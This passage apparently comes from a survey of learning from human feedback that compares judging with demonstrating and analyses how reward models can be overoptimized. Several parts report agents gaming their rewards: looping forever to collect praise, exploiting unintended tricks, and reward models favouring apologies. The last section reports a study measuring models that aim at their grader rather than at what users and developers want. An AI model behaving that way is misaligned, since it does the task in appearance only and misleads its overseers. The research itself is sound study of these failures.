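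In the feedback sessions, students trained a version of TAMER. In the demonstration sessions, they drove the cart or car themselves and a program learned to copy them. Both programs chose actions by looking up the most similar situations they had stored, and neither received the task's own reward. After every teaching attempt, the researchers tested the agent on 1,000 attempts without the student.

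Demonstration outperformed feedback on both tasks, but the gap almost disappeared in the sessions where each method was used second. Feedback seemed to benefit from the student's earlier experience of the task, while demonstration gained little in Mountain Car and got clearly worse in Cart Pole.

This finding rests on very few people. A simulated coin toss decided the order, and feedback came first for 14 of the 16 students in Cart Pole. In Mountain Car it came first for 9 of 13, after three students failed to finish. The Cart Pole results for feedback in second place and demonstration in first place therefore come from the same two students. If those two were good teachers, that alone could explain both patterns.

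The instructions may also have affected the results. After 11 students had finished, the researchers started telling people to give feedback often. Agents trained by feedback then did better on both tasks, but so did agents trained by demonstration, which the new advice should not have affected. The last five students may just have been more capable. Knox and colleagues called the work a pilot study and ran no significance tests because the sample was so small.

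They also fixed the number of attempts rather than the number of minutes. In Cart Pole, a student who controls the cart well keeps the pole up for longer and so records more data per attempt. An untrained agent soon drops the pole, which leaves its trainer little time to press a key. Demonstration may therefore have done better partly because it had more teaching time.

Judging also has little chance to outperform demonstrating in Cart Pole. With only two actions, demonstrating the right one gives the agent no more information than marking the wrong one, and the demonstrator doesn't have to react to the agent's behavior. Mountain Car has a third action, coasting, but the best policy never uses it.

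Knox and colleagues concluded that people need more preparation to give feedback than to demonstrate. Driving with keys is like playing a video game, while scoring an agent is simple but unfamiliar. They recommended that trainers first learn to do the task or watch someone do it well. This weakens the claim that judging takes less skill than demonstrating. In Mountain Car, the car has to back away from the goal to build up speed, and a trainer who doesn't know this may well punish the agent for doing so.

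Feedback did have one advantage, which was that the trainer could see what the agent had learned because the agent was acting on it. In Mountain Car, agents that copied demonstrations consistently performed much worse than the demonstrations themselves, but the students who gave the demonstrations saw only their own driving and couldn't notice the difference.

### What each kind of help asks of a person

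Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared two kinds of live help from 20 people with no background in machine learning. Ten scored the agent's last action, and the other ten recommended its next one. The people who recommended actions were more accurate than the scorers, gave more advice per attempt and were willing to help for longer. They also rated their own accuracy higher than the scorers rated theirs.

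Recommending an action differs somewhat from demonstrating a task, because the agent stays in control. Still, the result shows that scoring is not always the easier job. A person who knows the right move can name it, but to score the agent they have to watch what it does, compare that with the right move and respond in time.

Demonstrations take longer to collect when the controls are awkward. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), participants failed at least 5 times on average while trying to provide 10 successful demonstrations, so at least a third of their attempts were unusable. Many complained about the joystick.

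How long demonstrating takes also depends on who chooses the demonstrations. *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024) tested three systems on a navigation task. In one, called EARLY, the agent asked for the examples it expected to learn most from. In another, people chose their own demonstrations; they disagreed about which would help most and spent about 2.2 times as long as with EARLY. A third system also let the agent decide when to ask, but took 3.6 times as long as EARLY. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* later reduced the median human time by 60 per cent compared with EARLY.

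Better tools and questions can also speed up judging. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people experienced in reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes with each of two tools. They gave more useful feedback when they could explore and compare whole groups of behaviours than when they compared pairs. Bıyık reports that choosing more informative questions made learning from comparisons 10 times as data-efficient as earlier methods. Letting people say in words what the robot should change was almost twice as fast as having them compare pairs, because they watched only one movement.

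These differences between tools are as large as any we might expect between judging and showing, so a study that compares a good tool for one with a poor tool for the other will mostly measure the difference in tool quality.

### Why the Bowling result does not settle it

The most striking evidence for judging is that Deep TAMER beat DQfD, the previous best agent at Atari Bowling, after 15 minutes of human scores. Warnell and colleagues took this as a sign that scoring works better than demonstration when a task is hard to perform but easy to critique. That may well be true, but the two agents differed in much more than the form of human help. Warnell and colleagues also didn't train DQfD themselves, but used the Bowling score that Hester and colleagues had published.

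| | Deep TAMER | DQfD |
|---|---|---|
| People | Nine trainers who had each played two games | An expert game tester |
| Human input | 15 minutes of live scores, after 10 minutes of practice | Three to twelve recorded games |
| Preparation | Encoder trained on screens from random play | Network trained on the recordings |
| Learns from | Human scores only | Recordings and the game's own reward |
| Chooses actions by | Highest predicted score | Highest predicted total of future rewards |
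| Practice | About 18,000 steps | Up to 200 million steps |

Any of these differences could have affected the result. For example, the encoder left Deep TAMER with only about 2,000 parameters to learn from its trainer. A program that copied human play might also have learned quickly from the encoder's compressed version of the screen. A fairer test would have had the same nine people play for 15 minutes and trained the same network to copy them.

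Imitation alone would probably still have lost, because six of the nine agents outplayed their own trainers, which an agent that only copies its trainer would struggle to do. This result supports the researchers' argument better than the comparison with DQfD does, although each trainer's level was estimated from just two games.

### Ten thousand items of everything

Metz and colleagues simulated all the human input to avoid differences between people. Their ten tasks were six simulated movement tasks, such as walking and swimming, one robot arm task and three driving tasks. For each task, they generated 10,000 items of each kind of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such descriptions. Most items covered up to 50 steps of behaviour. They trained a reward model on each kind of feedback,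 then used it to train a new agent.

No kind of feedback was best on every task. Descriptions often did best, but they did worse than demonstrations on the swimming task. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons usually got worse by more than those trained on demonstrations.

With demonstrations, the reward model learned to prefer expert behaviour to random behaviour, but its predictions often matched the true reward poorly. Even so, agents trained on these predictions came close to expert performance on the humanoid task. An agent may not need an accurate reward as long as the reward leads it towards better behaviour.

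The same number of ratings, comparisons or demonstrations can take different amounts of human time. At the speeds that White and colleagues measured, 10,000 ratings would take a person about 12 hours and 10,000 comparisons about 19. Recording 10,000 demonstrations of 50 steps each would take about 7 hours at 20 steps a second, not counting failures. Recording demonstrations for the humanoid would be practically impossible, since nobody can control that many joints by hand. The simulated demonstrations came from trained agents.

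Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations did better than comparisons when queries were few, but each demonstration gives the agent many constraints at once. If an expert demonstrates a 10-step task with four possible actions per step, the agent learns that the chosen action at each step is at least as good as the other three. That gives 30 constraints, while a comparison gives one. But demonstrating 10 steps may also take longer than answering one question, and the researchers counted queries rather than minutes.

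### How much information fits into an hour

Every kind of help can be measured on the same scale, in bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Deep TAMER's trainers gave about 1,000 scores in 15 minutes, or 4,000 an hour. If each score says only "good" or "bad", an hour contains at most 4,000 bits, and fewer if one answer is more common. When 90 per cent of scores are "good", each carries 0.47 bits on average, and the hour contains about 1,900. Warnell and colleagues also mention a rate of one score every 25 steps, which would mean about 2,900 scores an hour rather than 4,000.

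Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons provide a few hundred bits an hour. They don't show how they got this figure, but it fits their contractors' speed of about 750 comparisons an hour. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so the limit is 750 bits an hour. If 10 per cent of the answers are wrong and the learner can't tell which, each provides only about 0.53 bits, for a total of about 400 bits an hour.

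Demonstrations seem to be in a different league. Bignold and colleagues count a recommended action as $\log_2 n$ bits when there are $n$ actions to choose from. With the four actions of Bowling and 20 actions a second, an hour of play would contain

$$20 \times 3600 \times \log_2 4 = 144{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

This figure is 36 times the limit for scores and several hundred times the estimate for comparisons, but it is far too high. It would be right only if the player made a fresh, unpredictable choice 20 times a second, and people hold a key down or wait. In the experiment by Knox and colleagues, the agent kept repeating the last key pressed, so a single decision could fill dozens of recorded steps.

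Suppose the player changes action with probability $q$ at each step, and is then equally likely to pick any of the other three actions. The information per step is

$$h(q) + q\log_2 3, \qquad h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

The first term measures uncertainty about whether the action changes, and the second about which action comes next. If the player changes action once a second on average, $q$ is 0.05 and each step contains about 0.37 bits instead of 2. With one change every five seconds, each step contains about 0.1 bits.

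| One hour of human help | Most information it could contain |
|---|---|
| Scores, good and bad equally common | 4,000 bits |
| Scores, 90% good | 1,900 bits |
| Comparisons, no mistakes | 750 bits |
| Comparisons, 10% wrong | 400 bits |
| Demonstration, new choice at every step | 144,000 bits |
| Demonstration, one change of action per second | 26,000 bits |
| Demonstration, one change every five seconds | 7,000 bits |

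Even the lowest figure for demonstrations is probably too high. A Bowling player only decides where to stand, and when and in which of two directions to curve the ball. If the position and the timing each have 32 distinguishable settings, each ball involves 11 bits. At one ball every 10 seconds, an hour of play would contain about 4,000 bits, the same as an hour of scores.

Much of this information is also useless to the agent. If a player happens to release the ball a tenth of a second later than usual, this adds bits to the recording but doesn't help the agent learn to bowl. The agent also learns only what it could not already predict from a demonstration. An action it already predicts with a probability of 95 per cent adds just 0.07 bits. This is why extra laps in Ross and colleagues' racing game added little.

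Like demonstrations, scores become predictable, but the agent keeps producing new behaviour for the person to judge. The agent therefore probably learns more from the first few minutes of demonstration than from the first few of judging, especially when there are many possible actions. By the end of the hour, it may be learning more from judging. We can't tell from bit counts when this change happens, because they measure how much a person could communicate, not how much the agent learns.

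### Learning from ranked failures

Another possible advantage of judging is that the agent may become better at the task than the person, though agents trained on demonstrations sometimes surpass their teachers too.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called T-REX. It takes several poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best and looks for a reward that gives higher scores to the better ones. The agent then practises to maximise that reward. Earlier methods usually looked for a reward that made the demonstrations look nearly perfect, so an agent trained on clumsy demonstrations turned out clumsy too.

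Suppose three recordings of a game show a player collecting one, two and three coins, and someone ranks the recordings with more coins higher. A reward of 1 per coin explains the ranking. An agent that maximises this reward will try to collect ten coins, even though no recording shows a player collecting more than three.

T-REX gets enough training data from a few recordings by cutting them into thousands of pairs of short clips and assuming that the clip from the better recording is better. It then trains the reward model with the same Bradley–Terry formula that Christiano and colleagues used for human comparisons. It doesn't need a record of which buttons the player pressed.

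In the main Atari experiment, T-REX learned from 12 demonstrations by a partly trained agent, ranked by their true scores. It scored higher than the best demonstration in seven of eight games and more than twice as high in four.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
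| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

If the coin collector's better games also lasted longer, a reward for every second of play would explain the ranking just as well, and the agent might learn to survive without collecting anything. Something similar happened in Pong, where the agent came to prefer long games with no clear winner. In Qbert, the learned reward predicted high scores poorly. The agent got its huge score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that never appeared in the demonstrations.

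T-REX did less well when people supplied the recordings or the rankings. With recordings of human beginners, again ranked by their true scores, it clearly beat the best recording in three of five games, but not in Ms. Pac-Man or Montezuma's Revenge. Brown and colleagues also asked online workers to compare the original 12 recordings in pairs, with six answers per pair. Even after a majority vote, the workers ranked only 63 to 88 per cent of pairs correctly, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best recording in five of eight games.

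Twelve recordings form 66 pairs, so with up to six answers per pair, T-REX used at most 396 human answers per game, compared with the 5,500 that Christiano and colleagues used. The two results aren't directly comparable, because each answer in T-REX covers whole games, which take longer to watch than clips of a second or two. The demonstrations were also deliberately weak, so they were easy to beat. But the experiment shows that a small amount of judging can make poor demonstrations much more valuable.

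Sometimes judging is unnecessary. On simulated running tasks, T-REX usually did about as well when it ranked a learner's recordings by time, treating later ones as better. A person who records their own practice sessions produces such a ranking without extra work, provided they are actually improving.

### When checking is simpler than doing

A learner can beat its teacher more easily when good results are easier to recognise than to produce. Checking a completed sudoku takes about a minute, for example, while solving it may take an hour. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied whether the same difference helps language models learn from human preferences.

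A developer can train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, by making the preferred answers more probable. Another method is to train a reward model on those choices first, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The second method usually works better, which is puzzling because the reward model contains no information that was not already in the human choices.

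In theory, the two routes can be equivalent. A language model's own probabilities can serve as a reward for an answer $\xi$:

$$r_\pi(\xi) = \sum_{h} \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h)$$

Here $a_h$ is the next word and $s_h$ is the text so far. Direct training adjusts this reward to fit people's choices. Swamy and colleagues proved that direct training and training with a separate reward model produce the same language model if the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards and both methods find their best solution.

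In practice, training through a reward model worked better than training directly on human preferences. On a summarisation task, both methods started with the same language model and the same human preferences, and used the same training algorithm. For the indirect method, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each text, and the reward model picked the best and worst to train on. With GPT-4o as the judge, these models had win rates 10 to 12 percentage points higher than those trained directly. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers used only part of the human data.

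Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations and found most support for the idea that learning to check a solution is easier than learning to produce one. In their example of a maze, a program learning a reward only needs to learn that good routes reach the goal without going through walls, while a program learning a policy directly needs to learn the best direction at every square. Once the first program has learned its rule, it can work out the directions by practising, without more human feedback.

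If this is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as producing, and it largely did. For two-word summaries, training against a reward model improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point. The researchers also tried a score that counts how many words of a stored reference summary appear in the right order. To predict this score, the reward model would have to contain the reference summary for every text, and a program that contained them could output them directly. Training against a reward model gave no improvement on this score.

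This helps explain why the form of human help matters more in some tasks than in others. In Cart Pole, knowing whether a push was right is almost the same as knowing which way to push. In Bowling, counting fallen pins is much simpler than knowing when to curve the ball. Judging should therefore do better relative to demonstrating in Bowling than in Cart Pole, and it seems to.

But both routes in the experiment used human judgments, so it doesn't show that judging works better than demonstrating. Swamy and colleagues cite similar results for demonstrations, where learning a reward from examples and then practising can work better than copying the examples. Practising against a learned reward model seems to be what helps, and people can train that model with either judgments or demonstrations. The theory also concerns what is simple for a network to learn. A person can see at a glance whether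 a shirt is neatly folded, but a reward model may need many examples to learn the same thing.

### A fair test of one hour

To find out which method makes better use of an hour, researchers would have to give the same people equal time with judging and demonstrating. They should count all the time each person spends, including instructions, practice, failed demonstrations and watching the agent. Half of the participants should start with each method, and the test needs more people than Knox and colleagues had, so that two unusual students can't decide the result. If the average difference between the methods is half as large as its typical variation from person to person, about 34 people would need to try both for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

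The choice of tasks matters just as much. Some should be easy to perform but hard to judge, such as Mountain Car might be for people who have learned to drive the car but not to recognise a good move when someone else is driving. Others should be hard to perform but easy to judge, as the original Bowling game would be.

Researchers should start all the agents from the same pretrained network and give them the same number of practice steps. They should use each kind of human input, judgments and demonstrations, to train one agent directly and another through a reward model, because the results of Swamy and colleagues suggest that the training method can matter as much as the kind of input. They should test the agents after 5, 15 and 60 minutes of human time, since agents trained on demonstrations may lead early and fall behind later.

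Studies comparing the two methods should also measure effort. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels, but the researchers added it partway through, so the first three participants didn't complete it. A final session in which people could stop whenever they liked would show which kind of teaching they are willing to continue. People judge the game Bowling well but play it badly, so if an hour of demonstrations still produced a better agent there than an hour of judging, it would be hard to argue that judging is the better use of a person's time.

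## What a person's score means and how long it stays reliable

A fair test of human scoring also depends on how the agent interprets a score. A trainer who presses the "good" key may mean that the last move earned a point, that it leads somewhere good, that it was better than what the agent usually does, or only that it was the right move. Each meaning needs a different learning rule, and with the wrong rule an agent can learn from sensible scores to do something the trainer never wanted.

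### One key press, four learning rules

Suppose a trainer gives a score of $f = +1$ when the robot in the corridor moves right from square 3.

| What the score means | Learning rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A reward | Move $Q(s,a)$ towards $f + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ | Q-learning on human scores |
| A Q-value | Move the predicted score $\hat H(s,a)$ towards $f$ | TAMER |
| An advantage | Change the policy's parameters $\theta$ by $\alpha f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ | COACH |
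| A vote | Add one "right" vote for this action in this state | Advise |

If the robot already expects 1 from square 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, its target is 1.9 under the reward rule but 1 under TAMER's, which relies on the trainer to account for later consequences. The other two rules have no target. COACH makes the action more likely. SABL, a method related to Advise, also estimates how often a trainer stays silent, so that silence can count as evidence. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the experiments with Advise used a simulated judge, so they don't show whether people's scores behave like votes.

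The rules differ most in how they handle repeated praise. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) introduced COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) and showed how praise can make a robot trained with TAMER behave worse. They first rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, which gave that action a high predicted score. They also taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. The single reward was lower than the predicted score, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still until it fell below the estimate for driving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to do it again.

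### The same step, praised and punished

TAMER and Advise assume that a person gives a move the same score throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. Bad dogs walked straight across the green, alright dogs took a detour around it, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant moved a slider between −50, labelled as scolding and a mild electric shock, and 50, labelled as treats and praise.

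In the first two attempts, each dog behaved as described. In the third, all the dogs took the detour, so every participant scored the same first step from the same square.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score for the step | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the dog for taking the alright route when that was an improvement and punished it when it was not. An advantage behaves similarly. Suppose the bad, alright and good routes are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The alright route then has an advantage of +0.3 for a dog that always takes the bad route and −0.4 for one that always takes the good route.

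However, if people scored the advantage, a dog that always takes the detour should get zero for taking it again. People instead punished that dog at least as harshly as a dog that had been good and got worse. They may have been comparing its behaviour with what they hoped to see by the third attempt. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that scores depend on the agent's past behaviour, but weaker evidence that people score the advantage.

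### Teaching with COACH

COACH does not need a model of the trainer's scores. If the robot in the corridor moves right half the time, a score of +1 for moving right might raise the probability of that move from 50 to 62 per cent. The same score would raise a probability of 90 per cent only to 91, with the same step size. Praise therefore has less effect as a habit forms, which suits trainers who praise familiar behaviour less over time. When the trainer stops scoring, the policy stays as it is.

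A score can also apply to earlier moves. COACH keeps a running total called an eligibility trace:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

It then changes the policy by $\alpha f e$. $\lambda$ sets how quickly credit for old moves fades. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this on a wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. For ordinary scores of +1 and −1, they set $\lambda$ to 0.95, which halves the credit about every half second. For a special score of +4, they used 0.9999, so the credit takes nearly four minutes to halve.

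One of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. To teach it to drive to a cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave it +4, which rewarded the whole approach. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the two that combined several parts. The only trainer had helped design COACH, so the comparison shows what COACH makes possible rather than how well most people would teach with it.

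*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep COACH, which extends COACH to raw images. Like Deep TAMER, it uses an image encoder trained on random play and learns repeatedly from stored scores. An extra term in the update keeps the probabilities of different actions close together, so a few scores can change what the agent does.

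Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH in the video game Minecraft, where two of them taught it to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task needed 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 scores, most of which were negative and came early. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block but needed many more scores before its behaviour changed. While patrolling, it often stopped, and in some runs it permanently forgot what it had learned. The researchers tuned both methods informally and knew how they worked, so they left testing with ordinary users to later research.

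Replaying old scores is also hard to reconcile with the idea behind COACH, that a person's score depends on the agent's current behavior. Deep COACH corrects for changes in how often the agent chooses a stored action, but not for changes in what the score meant. If a trainer praises a detour in the second minute because it is an improvement, that praise is still in the buffer in the tenth minute, when the trainer would punish the same detour.

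### The agent that never arrives

Treating scores as rewards to add up can fail even when the trainer is perfectly consistent. Suppose a goal is five steps away. A trainer gives +1 for each step towards it and nothing for a step back, and reaching the goal ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that walks straight to the goal collects

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^4 \approx 4.9$$

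An agent that steps forward and back for ever collects a point on every other move:

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50$$

The agent gets ten times as much reward by never reaching the goal as it does by reaching it. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this problem, because a step forward scores 1 and a step back scores 0.

This can happen even when the discount factor $\gamma$ is well below 1. When the agent is one step from the goal, finishing earns 1, while stepping back and forth forever earns $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is larger whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.62.

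The trainer can remove the trap by giving −1 for each step back. Moving back and forth then earns $1 - 0.99 + 0.99^2 - \dots$, or about 0.5, because the praise and blame nearly cancel, much as the bonuses do in the shaping theorem. The designer can also remove the trap by sending the agent back to the start whenever it reaches the goal and letting it keep earning points.

| Behaviour, with $\gamma = 0.99$ | No penalty for stepping back | −1 for stepping back | No penalty, but the goal leads back to the start |
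|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the goal | 4.9 | 4.9 | 100 |
| Stepping forward and back for ever | 50 | 0.5 | 50 |

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used this trap to find out what people intend. If an owner gives a dog a biscuit for each step towards the house, a dog that wants biscuits will walk back and forth on the path. A dog that takes the biscuits as a sign of what is correct will go inside. A learner of the second kind works out which target policy $\pi^*$ best explains the feedback so far:

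$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

In three sets of experiments, people strongly tended to give rewards and punishments that would suit a learner that treats them as votes, rather than one that tries to collect as much reward as possible. In the last set, people taught live learners of both kinds. These results support reading a score as a vote, while the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues supports reading it as something closer to the advantage. Both findings are evidence against adding up scores as if they were points.

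### People praise more than they punish

The trap would matter less if trainers regularly punished steps in the wrong direction. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) examined the scores given by 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more praise than punishment, and one gave equal amounts. Eight Tetris trainers gave mostly praise even though their agents could not clear 10 lines in a game.

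This is another reason to doubt that people score the exact advantage. An agent's advantages average zero over its own choices, so praise and punishment should balance. COACH can still work when trainers are somewhat generous. If a trainer adds 1 to every score, the extra point pushes the policy right after a move right and left after a move left, and these pushes cancel on average. But Deep COACH always takes its most likely action, so the extra praise may strengthen whatever it already does.

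Knox and Stone found that agents trained to add up a person's scores can collect more predicted human reward as they get worse at the task. They took reward models from 19 Mountain Car trainers and trained new agents on each model with different discount factors. With a factor of 1, the agents ended up with the worst possible performance on all 19 models. With 0.99, this happened on 18. They watched five of the agents trained with a factor of 1, and all five were repeating the same loop of behavior.

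Those trainers had originally taught agents that looked only one step ahead, and they might have scored a far-sighted agent differently. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 other people train a robot that used one of five discount factors to cross a small maze. Some trainers adapted, and most of those working with factors of 0.99 and 1 gave more punishment than praise. Their robots still reached the goal less often than those that looked one step ahead. Of the 42 final reward models, 35 contained at least one loop that would have rewarded the robot for staying away from the goal.

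*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes robots that returned to the start after reaching the goal and kept receiving rewards. In this setup, they learned about as well with a discount factor of 0.99 as with 0. Those with the higher discount factor also learned more about the task. Of the 19 that had reached the goal five times in training, 18 could find it from every starting square off the usual path, and 9 found another route when the researchers blocked that path. No robot with a discount factor below 0.9 found another route.

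These results make short-sighted learning the safer choice for tasks that end at a goal, but a robot that only knows which step a person would praise can't work out a new route. Far-sighted learning is harder in large tasks, where an agent can't update its estimates for every state at once. When Knox and Stone limited the updates mostly to squares near the robot, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. The robot kept returning to the praised squares near the start, which already had high value estimates.

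### Scores that drift, and fifty people who disagree

A trainer's standards also change in longer sessions. In a search task, a person may at first praise an agent for wandering around, then later expect it to go straight to the target. *Pref-GUIDE* examined the scores 50 people gave in the GUIDE experiments and found that similar-looking behaviour often received very different scores at different times, especially in the two mazes.

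The researchers treat this as inconsistency. But if scores depend on how good the agent already is, as in the experiment with the virtual dogs, some of the apparent inconsistency may be a consistent response to an improving agent. Either way, a model that predicts scores from behaviour alone will have trouble. Suppose a trainer gives wandering 0.6 in the first minute, but by the eighth minute gives it 0.1 and gives heading for the treasure 0.5. A model that learns from all three scores then has examples of wandering scored both above and below heading for the treasure.

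*Pref-GUIDE* avoids comparing scores from different parts of the session. It takes 10 scored items in a row, covering five seconds, and compares each with every other, which gives

$$\binom{10}{2} = \frac{10 \times 9}{2} = 45$$

comparisons. If two scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range, it records no preference. It then moves the window along and trains a reward model on all the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. In the example, only the eighth-minute scores for wandering and for heading to the treasure could fall into the same window, and there the treasure wins.

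All 45 comparisons follow from the order of 10 scores, which holds at most about 22 bits, so they are not 45 separate judgments. The advantage comes from discarding differences that probably reflect a change in standards, not from adding information.

A second version of the method also deals with differences between trainers. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of the 50 people, then had all 50 models vote on each pair of clips. The average vote became the training label, so an even split counted as a tie.

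The agents first trained with live human scores for 5 minutes in Bowling and 10 minutes in each maze. They then continued training without a person for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the mazes.

| Task | One person's comparisons, against GUIDE | Votes of all 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Better with the 15 trainers who did best on cognitive tests | Best of the methods in the main comparison, which had no expert-designed reward |
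| Find Treasure | Better with those 15 trainers, slightly worse with all 50 | Better than GUIDE and the expert-designed reward |
| Hide-and-Seek | Better with those 15 trainers | Better than GUIDE and the expert-designed reward |

With voting, agents did about as well across all 50 trainers as across the best 15, so their performance depended much less on who had trained them. Combining everyone's comparisons in a single model worked better in Bowling but not in the mazes, where people's labels conflicted more.

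It is impressive that the votes beat a reward written by experts, which rewarded the agent for exploring and getting closer to its target. But each maze required 50 people to score for 10 minutes each, or more than eight hours in total, and an expert might write a better reward in that time. The result is most useful where many people will use the same agent, or where nobody can write down what counts as progress.

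### What happens when a model replaces the person

After the trainers left, the agents in the mazes practised for another 50 minutes, using a model fitted to 10 minutes of the trainers' scores. The longer and harder an agent optimises such a model, the more likely it is to find behaviour that the model overrates.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. Answers A and B each appear 49 per cent of the time and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. Answer C appears 2 per cent of the time and has a true quality of 0.4, but an irrelevant feature raises its score from the reward model. The model scores A, B and C at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks reliable on ordinary examples.

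If the system draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, then the more answers it draws, the more strongly it optimises for predicted reward.

| Answers drawn | Average predicted reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first the system benefits because it picks A over B. Then C starts to turn up in almost every draw and gets picked. The predicted reward rises throughout, so tracking it doesn't reveal the problem.

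Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. They would have needed a huge number of human labels, so they had one "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimised language models against those, and checked the results with the gold model. In the notation of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the gold score for reinforcement learning follows

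$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. The score peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. The gain falls back to zero when $d$ is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

The 2024 study found that the same curve fits models trained directly on people's choices, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. Researchers still lack the formula that would be most useful for deciding how much human time to pay for. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clear law for its effect.

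Newer studies show that these failures are ordinary. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned reward for writing critiques that matched people's. When the reward measured how many of the human points were covered, the model wrote far too many critiques, and its benchmark results fell as its reward rose. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalises unnecessary points. After longer training, the model began to repeat the same critique, so they told the system to check for repetition first. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

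Good test results may not reveal such errors. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies reward models that judge robots from images, found one whose evaluation hid its errors on the cases that training made more common. Answer C, for example, would appear only about twice in a test on 100 ordinary answers, so errors on it would have little effect on the overall result.

### Learning to aim at the grader

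An agent can exploit an error in a reward model without representing the reward model. A more capable agent may also learn what its grader rewards and aim for that. Ho and colleagues offer the example of parents who give a child candy for using the toilet. The parents hope the child will conclude that using the toilet is correct, rather than that it is a good way to get candy. As long as the parents reward the right thing, both conclusions lead to the same behaviour.

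Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart in language models:

1. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
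3. They gave both copies the same task and measured how much their behaviour differed.

For coding, they chose matters of style with no correct answer, such as single or double quotation marks. If $R_1$ is the share of programs with double quotes when the grader supposedly prefers them, and $R_2$ is the share when the grader supposedly prefers single quotes, the measure is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

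A positive number means that the model follows the grader over the other party. To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly matched each model to the party it was trained to please.

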